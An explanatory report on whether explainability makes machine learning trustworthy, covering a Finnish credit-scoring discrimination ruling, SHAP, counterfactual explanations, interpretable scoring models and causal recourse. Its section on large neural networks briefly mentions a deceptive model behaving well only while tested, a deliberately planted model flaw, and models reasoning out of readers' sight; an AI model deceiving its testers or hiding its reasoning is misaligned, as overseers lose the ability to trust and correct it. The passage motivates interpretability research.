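# Whether Explainability Is Enough for Trustworthy Machine Learning: Causal Reasoning, Fairness, Accountability and Transparency as Further Aims

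## What explainability means and how it became a demand on machine learning

Explainable machine learning is a field of research that tries to give people understandable reasons for the outputs of computer models, especially models too complicated to follow directly. Its advocates have often presented it as the way to make such systems trustworthy. Critics respond that a system can be explained and still rely only on correlation, treat people unfairly or leave no one accountable for harm. They propose causal reasoning, fairness, accountability and transparency as aims in their own right. Others care less about explanations than about how well a system performs in tests.

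### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes the case. When the man asked for reasons, the company first replied that it did not have to give any, then that it had relied on a rating from an outside credit-scoring service. He had no record of missed payments, so the service had scored him on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. It gave fewer points to members of groups in which bad credit records were more common, so men got fewer than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Nobody looked at his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish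 speaker.

The case raises five questions, and each of them stands for an aim that somebody has proposed for machine learning.

- What drove the score? This is the question of explainability. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year before taking the case to a tribunal.
- Do those drivers cause people to default? The scoring service knew that some groups miss payments more often. That leaves open whether anything about living in the countryside makes a person less able to pay, and the tribunal held that an address gives no ground for inferring it, even with statistics.
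- Was the refusal fair? The tribunal found discrimination on several grounds at once, ordered the company to stop, and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports the Ombudsman's view that this was the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending.
- Who answers for it? The lender had pointed to an outside firm, and its country manager said that no outside body should define its credit criteria. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), later reminded banks that they are responsible for the lawfulness of their lending whoever supplies the score. FIN-FSA's *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) reports that some lenders had still not checked their scoring criteria against equality law.
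- Is the model accurate? AlgorithmWatch gives no error rate, and the tribunal hardly needed one. On FIN-FSA's summary, the ruling prohibits the use of a customer's sex without exception, so a score that predicted default superbly would have failed as well.

The tribunal ruled on 21 March 2018. By April 2019 a second authority, the Data Protection Ombudsman, had ordered the company to tell one person what logic its automated decisions followed, according to the European Data Protection Board's web notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The Ombudsman was acting partly on that person's complaint. This order dealt with explanation, whereas the tribunal's had dealt with fairness, and neither depended on the other.

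### The basic terms

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as facts about a loan applicant, into an output, such as a score. A program trains the model by repeatedly adjusting the function's internal numbers until its outputs fit past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them.

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose intermediate steps are hidden. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives two possible reasons for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as is usually the case with deep neural networks, or it may be proprietary. The Finnish score seems to be a black box only because it is proprietary, since anyone with the table of points could probably have worked out the result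 by hand.

Explainability here means how far people can get understandable reasons for a model's outputs, by any method. Developers can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly, or they can keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Some post-hoc explanations, called feature attributions, give each input a share of the credit for the output. Others, called counterfactual explanations, state the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. The tribunal's remark that a woman would have got the loan has roughly this form. Rudin warns that "explanation" refers to how the model works, and that a reader can easily take it for an account of how the world works. For example, the man who learns that his sex lowered his score does not learn why men default more often.

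Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, which is how this report uses "explainability". Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models with a constrained form. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and found no agreement on either word, giving three incompatible definitions as examples. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already argued that interpretability covers several distinct ideas. He also doubted that whole families of models should be called interpretable, because a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural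 network.

"Transparency" causes the most confusion because it has a narrower and a wider sense. For Lipton, it means understanding how a model works, which can mean that a person could step through the entire model, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, likewise treat a transparent model as a "glass box". Fairness and accountability researchers tend to use the word more widely, to mean disclosure about a system and its makers, including the data, tests, uses and known faults. This report uses the wider sense, in which a company can be transparent about a model that nobody understands.

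### Trust and trustworthiness

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system that justifies that attitude. Authors often confuse the two. Some define trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended, which describes trust. The distinction matters because people can trust untrustworthy systems and ignore trustworthy ones.

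*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives a more exact account, in which a person can trust a system only if they stand to lose something and know it. Trusting the system then means believing that it will keep to a particular "contract", a behaviour that can be specified. The contract might be correct prediction, privacy or equal treatment. In the paper's example of credit scoring, the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks losing a loan he deserves. The same score can therefore merit the officer's trust without giving the applicant reason to trust it.

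In this vocabulary, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted forms of both trust and distrust, and concludes that researchers should aim for calibrated trust, which means avoiding unwarranted trust as much as unwarranted distrust. An explanation is harmful if it makes people trust a poor model more. The corresponding standard for behavior is appropriate reliance, or following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

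It also matters whose trust an author has in mind. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, distinguish between the users who work with a system, the subjects its outputs affect, and the controllers who build, buy or regulate it. They found that the literature concentrates on users. The Finnish applicant was a subject, and he heard about the score only after it had counted against him.

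### How explanation became a demand

Interest in explanation predates current AI models. Early AI programs mostly reasoned by applying logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so a program could print a trace of its steps. Even these traces did not satisfy users, and Gunning and Aha observe in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Machine learning later replaced most of these programs because it worked far better, and the readable traces disappeared.

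The research community around fairness, accountability and transparency started before the boom in explanation research, so its aims were not simply a reaction to that boom. It began with a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2014. The workshop's announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, drew on a White House report which had warned that decisions informed by big data could discriminate without anyone intending it. The organisers asked several questions, including how to remove discriminatory bias while keeping accuracy, how to test existing classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) for compliance with a policy, and how to design classifiers that are easy to interpret.

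Two years later, on 10 August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme devoted to explanation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The goal was that end users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" puts the official aim closer to calibrated trust than many later summaries do. DARPA's end user was someone like an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, who resembles the loan officer much more than the applicant.

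The call invited changes to deep networks that would make them easier to explain, alternative techniques that learn interpretable or causal models, and methods that probe a black box from outside to build an approximate model of it. It also included a chart illustrating an assumed "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Rudin later objected that the chart was not based on data and that the trade-off often does not exist when the inputs are already meaningful. According to Afroogh and colleagues, the programme made post-hoc methods mainstream, while interpretable designs became something of an afterthought.

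Work on DARPA's program began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. DARPA treated the link between explanation and trust as something to test. According to Gunning and Aha, the teams were to judge success by having people do tasks with and without explanations, then measuring their satisfaction, performance and understanding of the system, and whether they trusted it appropriately. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, counts about 12,700 participants in these studies.

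The demand for explainability also came from law. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and many researchers read it as granting a "right to explanation" to people affected by automated decisions. Lipton asked at the time how anyone could prove that such an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing".

Meanwhile the fairness workshops grew into a conference, known since 2020 as ACM FAccT. The conference's press release announced 17 papers and more than 450 attendees for the first meeting, in New York in February 2018. The conference has given some topics more attention than others, and *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), the community's study of its own output, called for more work on governance and accountability.

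### Necessary, sufficient or useful

People who say that trustworthy AI depends on explanation may mean that explanation is necessary, sufficient, or only useful for trustworthiness. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

The easiest case to make for explanations is that they are useful. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, no better than chance. Suppose, for example, that it is right for 80% of loan applicants with long credit histories and for 20% of an equal number without. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't improve the model's accuracy, but the loan officer now knows when to rely on it. Practitioners do find uses of this sort. Jessica Newman's *Explainability won't save AI* (Brookings) cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations in which most deployments of explanation methods served the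 organisations' own engineers, mainly as sanity checks. Afroogh and colleagues, who want research to move beyond post-hoc explanation, still accept that it is useful for debugging.

Researchers disagree about whether trustworthy machine learning requires explainability. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) holds that trustworthiness requires explainability first, and Newman writes that trust is unwarranted without sufficient understanding of how a system works. Doshi-Velez and Kim advocate interpretability but exempt systems whose errors have no serious consequences and systems validated by long use. They mention postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The collision avoidance example challenges the view that high stakes always call for an explanation. Lipton argues more generally that if trust is just confidence that a model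 will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model warrants trust and interpretability would serve no purpose.

Few authors argue in print that explainability alone makes machine learning trustworthy. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, though centred on explanation, also lists stability, responsibility and human-centredness as dimensions of trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller looked for explanation methods that would support each of the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, and listed none for several, including accuracy and auditability. Some authors still assume, more loosely, that explaining a system leads people to trust it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) found that papers on AI ethics principles mention trust most often alongside transparency and explainability, and usually assume the connection without showing it.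 *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) calls this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis, and adds that a good explanation may rightly lower trust by exposing a fault.

The dispute is therefore over whether explanation should be the main aim, with the others following from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the argument in favour. Designers cannot fully specify fairness or safety, or list every way a system might fail, so optimisation and testing will miss some problems. If people can see the system's reasoning, they can check it against standards that nobody has formalised. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede, however, that researchers on fairness and privacy made rapid progress by formalising their criteria, without needing interpretability.

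The Finnish loan partly fits their argument. The unfairness was plain once the factors behind the score were known, but that was because Finnish law already barred lenders from considering sex in credit decisions. If the only factors had been occupation and length of employment, the explanation would have been just as clear, but it would have left open whether the refusal was fair.

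## The case for explanation as the basis of trust

An explanation may not settle whether a refusal was fair, but without one people may not know there is anything to question. Nobody could object to the Finnish score's use of mother tongue until someone discovered it. Those who put explanation first think many failures follow this pattern. A model goes wrong in a way its makers did not foresee, so they have no test for it, and the remaining safeguard is a person who can see enough of the model's reasoning to notice the problem.

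### Goals that designers cannot fully specify

Doshi-Velez and Kim base their argument on a distinction between uncertainty and incompleteness. The estimated position of a missile may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it formally. A problem is incomplete when its formulation leaves out something that matters, and no score calculated from that formulation will reveal the omission. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. It could look excellent if judged on cholesterol alone. Another is gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The bias was an unintended pattern in the data that people noticed only afterwards.

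Perhaps the most persuasive case for explanation is that it can expose spurious cues. Rudin recounts how a neural network for reading chest X-rays picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's condition. Such a cue can improve accuracy as long as hospitals keep using their machines the same way. A radiologist who saw the network relying on it could reject it without a formal definition of relevance. Rudin opposes post-hoc explanation of black boxes in high-stakes decisions, but thinks even that would have exposed this fault. This is a guess, and a test on images from other hospitals might also have exposed it.

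The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors gave explanation a similar role in ethics in 2018. They compared 47 principles from six sets of AI principles and found that most fitted the four traditional principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. They added a fifth, "explicability", which combines intelligibility (how the system works) with accountability (who is responsible for how it works). In their view, explicability makes the other four workable. People must understand what good or harm a system is doing before they can promote the good and prevent the harm. They need to know how it would act in their place before they can sensibly delegate a decision to it, and they need some idea of why a bad outcome happened before they can hold anyone responsible for it.

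Critics have objected that medical ethics needs no fifth principle. A more important problem here is that explicability covers accountability as well as explainability. So even if Floridi and his co-authors are right, understandable reasons alone might not make the other principles workable. A hospital can also count deaths without knowing how its model works, which suggests that people can detect some harms before they understand them.

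### Sharing the credit among the inputs

The argument so far depends on somebody being able to produce the explanation. One of the main ways to do this is feature attribution, and its best-known technique comes from game theory. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem of dividing credit with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees choose to work. Employees may produce more profit together than separately, so it isn't obvious how much each has contributed. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is the extra profit an employee brings, averaged over all the groups they could join.

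For a model, the inputs take the place of the employees and the output takes the place of the profit. Let n be the number of inputs, and let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in group S are present. The share of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The right-hand bracket is the difference that i makes by joining S. The left-hand bracket is a weight: if the inputs join one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i.

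Suppose a credit score has two inputs, income and savings. The score is 0 with neither present, 10 with income alone, 20 with savings alone and 50 with both.

- If income joins first, it adds 10, and savings then add 40.
- If savings join first, they add 20, and income then adds 30.

Income's share is 20, the average of 10 and 30, and savings' share is 30, the average of 40 and 20. The shares add up to the score of 50. The two inputs would have produced a total of only 30 separately, and the method splits the remaining 20, which comes from their combination, equally between them.

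Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into a widely used method called SHAP. They proved that among all methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares, together with a base value, must add up to the model's output. A missing input must get no share. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. LIME, an earlier method, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's usual rule-of-thumb settings, its explanations can violate the first or third condition.

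The proof does not define what it means for an input to be absent. Most models cannot run if a value such as income is missing, so the analyst has to substitute one, and the choice can change the answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and zero as the substitute for each. Being male gets a share of 0 if the model's builders code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1 and adjust the model to make the same predictions. Using the average of each input as the substitute removes this discrepancy in linear models, but it means comparing a man with somebody half male and half female.

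More often, analysts average over many substitute values, which they may draw from the whole population or only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs that are present. Suppose a model uses income and ignores address, but the two are correlated. Drawing from similar people gives address a share of the prediction even though the model never uses it, while drawing from the whole population gives it none. Chen and colleagues note that one can read the whole-population version as an intervention, but only on the model's inputs. It does not describe what would happen if the applicant actually earned more.

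The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible groups doubles with every extra input. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion. In practice, analysts estimate the shares, and Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms for doing so.

### Finding the nearest input with a different output

A refused applicant may have little use for a list of each input's share in the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues for explanations that people can act on. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have made an offer at £45,000. He doesn't need to know how the model works internally to use this statement, which should help him understand the decision, give him grounds to contest it, and show him what to change to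 get a different result.

The search for a counterfactual explanation resembles training in reverse. During training, a program keeps the past cases fixed and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Here it keeps the model fixed and adjusts the case. Write x for the applicant's real inputs, x′ for the altered ones, f for the model and y′ for the output he wants. The program looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

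λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the altered case's output is from the desired output, and d measures how far the altered case is from the real applicant. The program finds the best x′ for a given λ, raises λ to give the squared term more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough. Different random starting points can lead to different answers. Wachter and colleagues consider this useful because several suggestions may help a person more than the single nearest one.

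The explanation depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data, then add up the results. A large change therefore adds little to the distance if people commonly differ by that much. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

They tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. Even this network had 941 weights, far too many for a student to make sense of. For each of five students, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network predict an average grade. With a cruder measure of distance, the search produced nonsense, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the scaled measure, it left everyone's earlier grades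 unchanged. It changed only the test score for the three white students, but for the two black students it also changed their race to white. This showed that the predictions depended on race, without anyone having to inspect the weights.

### Models that people can read directly

Rudin would rather not need a separate explanation at all. As an example of an interpretable model, Rudin gives a score for the risk that police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. Two or more prior arrests add one point, and five or more add another. A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance adds a point, and so does being 18 to 24 on release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. The total corresponds to a risk:

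| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has an estimated risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, for an estimated risk of 26.9%. A prisoner's lawyer could check the sum, correct a wrong entry and point out what the score leaves out, such as the seriousness of the latest offence. A machine-learning algorithm chose the items and the points, though the scoring system looks like something a committee might have drawn up. The algorithm searched for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that fitted past cases well, with a penalty for every item it used.

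Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanation is that an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. If it disagrees with the model in a tenth of cases, nobody can tell whether a given case is one of them. Even when an explanation agrees with the model's predictions, it can misdescribe how the model made them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions even though the model doesn't use race.

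This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a black box with a simpler model. It is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands. For example, it can be true that an income of £45,000 would have produced an offer, however complicated the model is. But Rudin also objects that explanations leave too much out. For one picture of a husky, a heat map meant to show which parts of the image a classifier used was nearly the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for the label "transverse flute". The map may have been accurate, but it didn't explain why the classifier would choose one label over the other.

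Rudin's alternative is appealing only if interpretable models predict nearly as well as black boxes, and in some cases they do. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use, which draws on more than 130 factors. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead, matched the performance of the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin suspects that interpretable models can often do this, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

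Both examples use tables of data whose columns already mean something, and the evidence for Rudin's view is good for data of this kind. For images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as a sparrow's head or throat. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. A later survey by Rudin and co-authors, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), still lists optimising scoring systems as one of ten open technical challenges. Another is getting the separate parts of a neural network to represent separate concepts.

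### Looking inside large neural networks

Rudin's remedy has no obvious counterpart for large language models, because a points-based score cannot do tasks such as summarising a contract. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to reverse-engineer these networks after training. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei argues that this work must go much faster. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, and he acknowledges in the essay that the company hopes to gain a commercial advantage from such research.

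Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, Amodei starts from what designers cannot specify. Engineers choose the training conditions but do not design the mechanisms that emerge, so they struggle to predict or rule out harmful behaviour. Amodei adds that behavioural tests are especially unreliable for detecting deception, since a deceptive model might behave well during the test, and compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. Amodei also points to mortgage decisions, where a legal duty to explain prevents lenders from using models whose decisions they cannot explain.

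A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, usually responds to several unrelated concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers use a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that each correspond to something recognisable, such as hedging or hesitation. They call these combinations features, although they are patterns inside the network and not inputs like income. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the output changes, and trace how one feature activates another. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin.

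Researchers can alter a feature, which is useful because it lets them test a proposed explanation by changing the computation it describes. The weak point is coverage, since Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools, which shows that the tools can help but not that they were necessary.

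Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet that within five to ten years it would provide something like an MRI scan for AI. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and fewer researchers now expect a complete account of a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced the change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what is going on, which makes looking inside the models more pressing.

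### Explanation joined to causal reasoning

Rudin's warning that the model and the world are different is especially relevant to scientists and engineers, who usually want to learn about both. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, propose to connect the two by combining explanation methods with causal analysis, which examines what happens when somebody changes a variable. They see uses in discovering scientific laws, improving designs and certifying systems as safe.

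Vinuesa and colleagues' best evidence comes from attempts to reduce drag in turbulent flows. Engineers trained a control program by trial and error. It did better when they rewarded it for acting on the structures in the flow that SHAP identified as most important than when they rewarded it for lowering the drag. Vinuesa and colleagues describe this as treating the cause and not the symptom. SHAP values describe the model, so they could not have established on their own that these structures cause drag. The causal reading is plausible because acting on the structures worked.

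For discovery, they favour methods that search for the simplest equation that fits the data, even if it is somewhat less accurate. They expect simple equations to work better in new conditions because they are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

Their proposal bears most directly on trust when a system is being certified. Performance tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test. If an explanation shows that a model relies on known physics, engineers have some reason to expect the model to work in other conditions. Vinuesa and colleagues call this a move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", though they would keep the performance tests and add checks on whether the explanations respect physical laws and stay stable when conditions change. The drag experiments support using explanations in design, but the article describes no system that a regulator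 has certified in this way.

### What the defenders promise, and where Rudin disagrees

Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation one of several ways to make gaps in a problem's formulation visible. They want researchers to test whether explanations work, on real tasks where possible, for instance by checking whether doctors who see them make better diagnoses. Lundberg and Lee go further, writing that correct interpretation "engenders appropriate user trust". However, their proof concerns how to divide credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, and their user studies compared the resulting shares with human intuition. Neither the proof nor the studies show that people who see the shares know when to rely on the model.

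According to Wachter and colleagues, a decision depended on a person's race if the nearest counterfactual changes it, but may still have depended on race if it doesn't, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs that matter. They think large-scale statistics are better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias. They also admit that their method treats inputs as if each could change independently of the rest. They defend this partly on the grounds that counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their files, and a mistake can affect one input alone, as when a clerk mistypes an income.

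Amodei would not yet require companies to scan their models, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He would have them disclose how they use interpretability in testing. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and that experts may be unable to use even an accurate one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* criticizes most methods for explaining only outputs. It proposes explaining the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality of the model too, because decision-makers also ask whether they can trust the data and what a feasible intervention would change.

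Rudin disagrees with the defenders of post-hoc methods partly over secrecy. Wachter and colleagues count it as an advantage that a lender can give counterfactual explanations without revealing its model. Rudin argues that this secrecy protects companies that profit from a black box without suffering the consequences of its mistakes. Rudin also doubts that the nearest counterfactual is the most useful one. An applicant might qualify by cutting his debt by $5,000 and increasing his savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Only he can judge which is easier, and he may discover that he was wrong once he tries.

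Lundberg and Lee also differ from Rudin in their assumptions about accuracy. They agree with her that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they developed SHAP because they believed that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often too complex to serve as their own explanations. Rudin replies that researchers often assume this without trying to build a good interpretable model, and reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Neither side can settle the matter in general, but people can check it for each application. Rudin suggests prohibiting black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task.

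## The case for adding causal reasoning

Rudin's arrest score is about as easy to read as a model can be. A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance adds a point, but nobody can tell from the score whether such arrests lead to later ones or just pick out people whom the police watch closely. The difference hardly matters for predicting arrests, but it matters a great deal for reducing them, because a programme that prevents ordinance arrests would help in the first case and might do nothing in the second. Supporters of causal reasoning think that many decisions for which people want trustworthy models raise questions like this, and that explaining a purely statistical model cannot answer them.

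### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The lowest level, association, covers what one observation indicates about another. The second, intervention, covers what happens if somebody sets a variable to a new value from outside. The third, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened if things had been different. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the levels with three medical questions: what a symptom indicates about the disease, whether aspirin will cure a headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

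Pearl writes the first kind of question as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x, and the second as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that we make x happen. The two probabilities can differ. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants have steady jobs. Of these, 90% repay their loans and 80% have a landline phone. Of the rest, 50% repay and 20% have a landline. Having a landline has no effect on anyone's ability to repay.

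- Seeing: 80% of the people with landlines have steady jobs, so their repayment rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.
- Doing: if the lender installed a landline for everybody, half of them would still have steady jobs, and the rate would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, the same as before.

The steady job is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so produces a correlation between them.

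If having a phone instead helped people get steady jobs, because employers could ring them, every figure in the lender's records could stay the same, but installing phones for everybody would raise repayment to 82%. The lender could not tell which story is true by collecting more data of the same kind. This illustrates Pearl's point that people can answer a question at one level only with information from that level or a higher one. Most machine learning stays on the first level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning on the first level and multi-armed bandits, which are algorithms that try out actions and learn from the results, on the second.

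A structural causal model supplies the missing information. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, define it as a set of equations, one for each variable in the model, together with background variables that stand for everything outside it. Each equation shows how other variables produce this one, and the equations together give a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For example, savings might follow the rule

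savings := 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. The sign := marks an instruction and not an equality that one can rearrange. A higher salary produces more savings, but a gift of savings does not produce a higher salary.

The do-operator replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into the variable. In the first phone story, do(landline) deletes the arrow from job to phone, so knowing the phone no longer helps predict the job. Counterfactual questions need more than the do-operator. According to *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), interventions usually concern whole populations, while counterfactuals concern an individual, including events that never happened to that individual.

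### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

A trained model is also a mechanism, in which changing an input can change the output. An explanation can therefore correctly identify what causes the output without showing what causes the outcome in the world. Suppose the lender trains a model on its records without including jobs among the inputs. The model will give higher scores to people with landlines, and a feature attribution will correctly show that the landline raises the score. In the first story, an applicant who installs a landline will get a better score but be no more likely to repay. The network that relied on the word "portable" in chest X-rays is a real example. Covering the word might have changed the network's output, but it would not have affected the patient's lungs.

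In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) accept that attributions help experts debug a model, but consider them "of dubious honesty" towards end users because a company could use them to win unearned trust. In their view, people can read a correlation as causal only after adjusting for all the confounders, which is rarely possible with natural data.

This seems too strict for some purposes. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish between contesting a decision and finding out how to get a better one. To contest a decision, a person needs to know which factors drove the model's decision, whether or not those factors affect the real outcome. The Finnish tribunal needed to know that the score used sex and mother tongue, and it could rule on that without knowing why people default. To get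 a better decision next time, a person has to act in the world, so causal relationships outside the model matter too.

### A loan refusal worked through

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show the difference with a small example. Recourse means the actions a person could take to obtain a better decision. A lender grants a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The lender's formula gives him 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short of the threshold. A plain counterfactual explanation changes one input and holds the other fixed. It correctly shows that, under this formula, he would have got the loan with a salary of $100,000 or with savings of $30,000.

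But if people in his position save 30% of their salary, as in the equation above, he can work out in three steps what a pay rise would do.

1. Use the facts to find his own value of U. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500 and he has $25,000, so U is $2,500.
2. Intervene on salary by setting it to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on salary. His savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the lender's total becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

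Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the total directly and another 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, so a rise of $10,000 is enough, instead of $25,000.

In other cases, the change suggested by the plain explanation won't work. A farming team might learn that its model predicts a better rice yield at a higher altitude. But moving the paddy uphill also lowers the temperature, by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the prediction may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the plain explanation is guaranteed to produce the inputs it describes only if the inputs a person changes don't affect any others. They also prove that, if the causal model is correct, the easiest recourse found with it never takes more effort than recourse based on the plain explanation.

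They also tried the method on German credit data, estimating the equations by linear regression on an assumed graph. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated a risky customer, the plain method suggested waiting six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the plain suggestions required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another.

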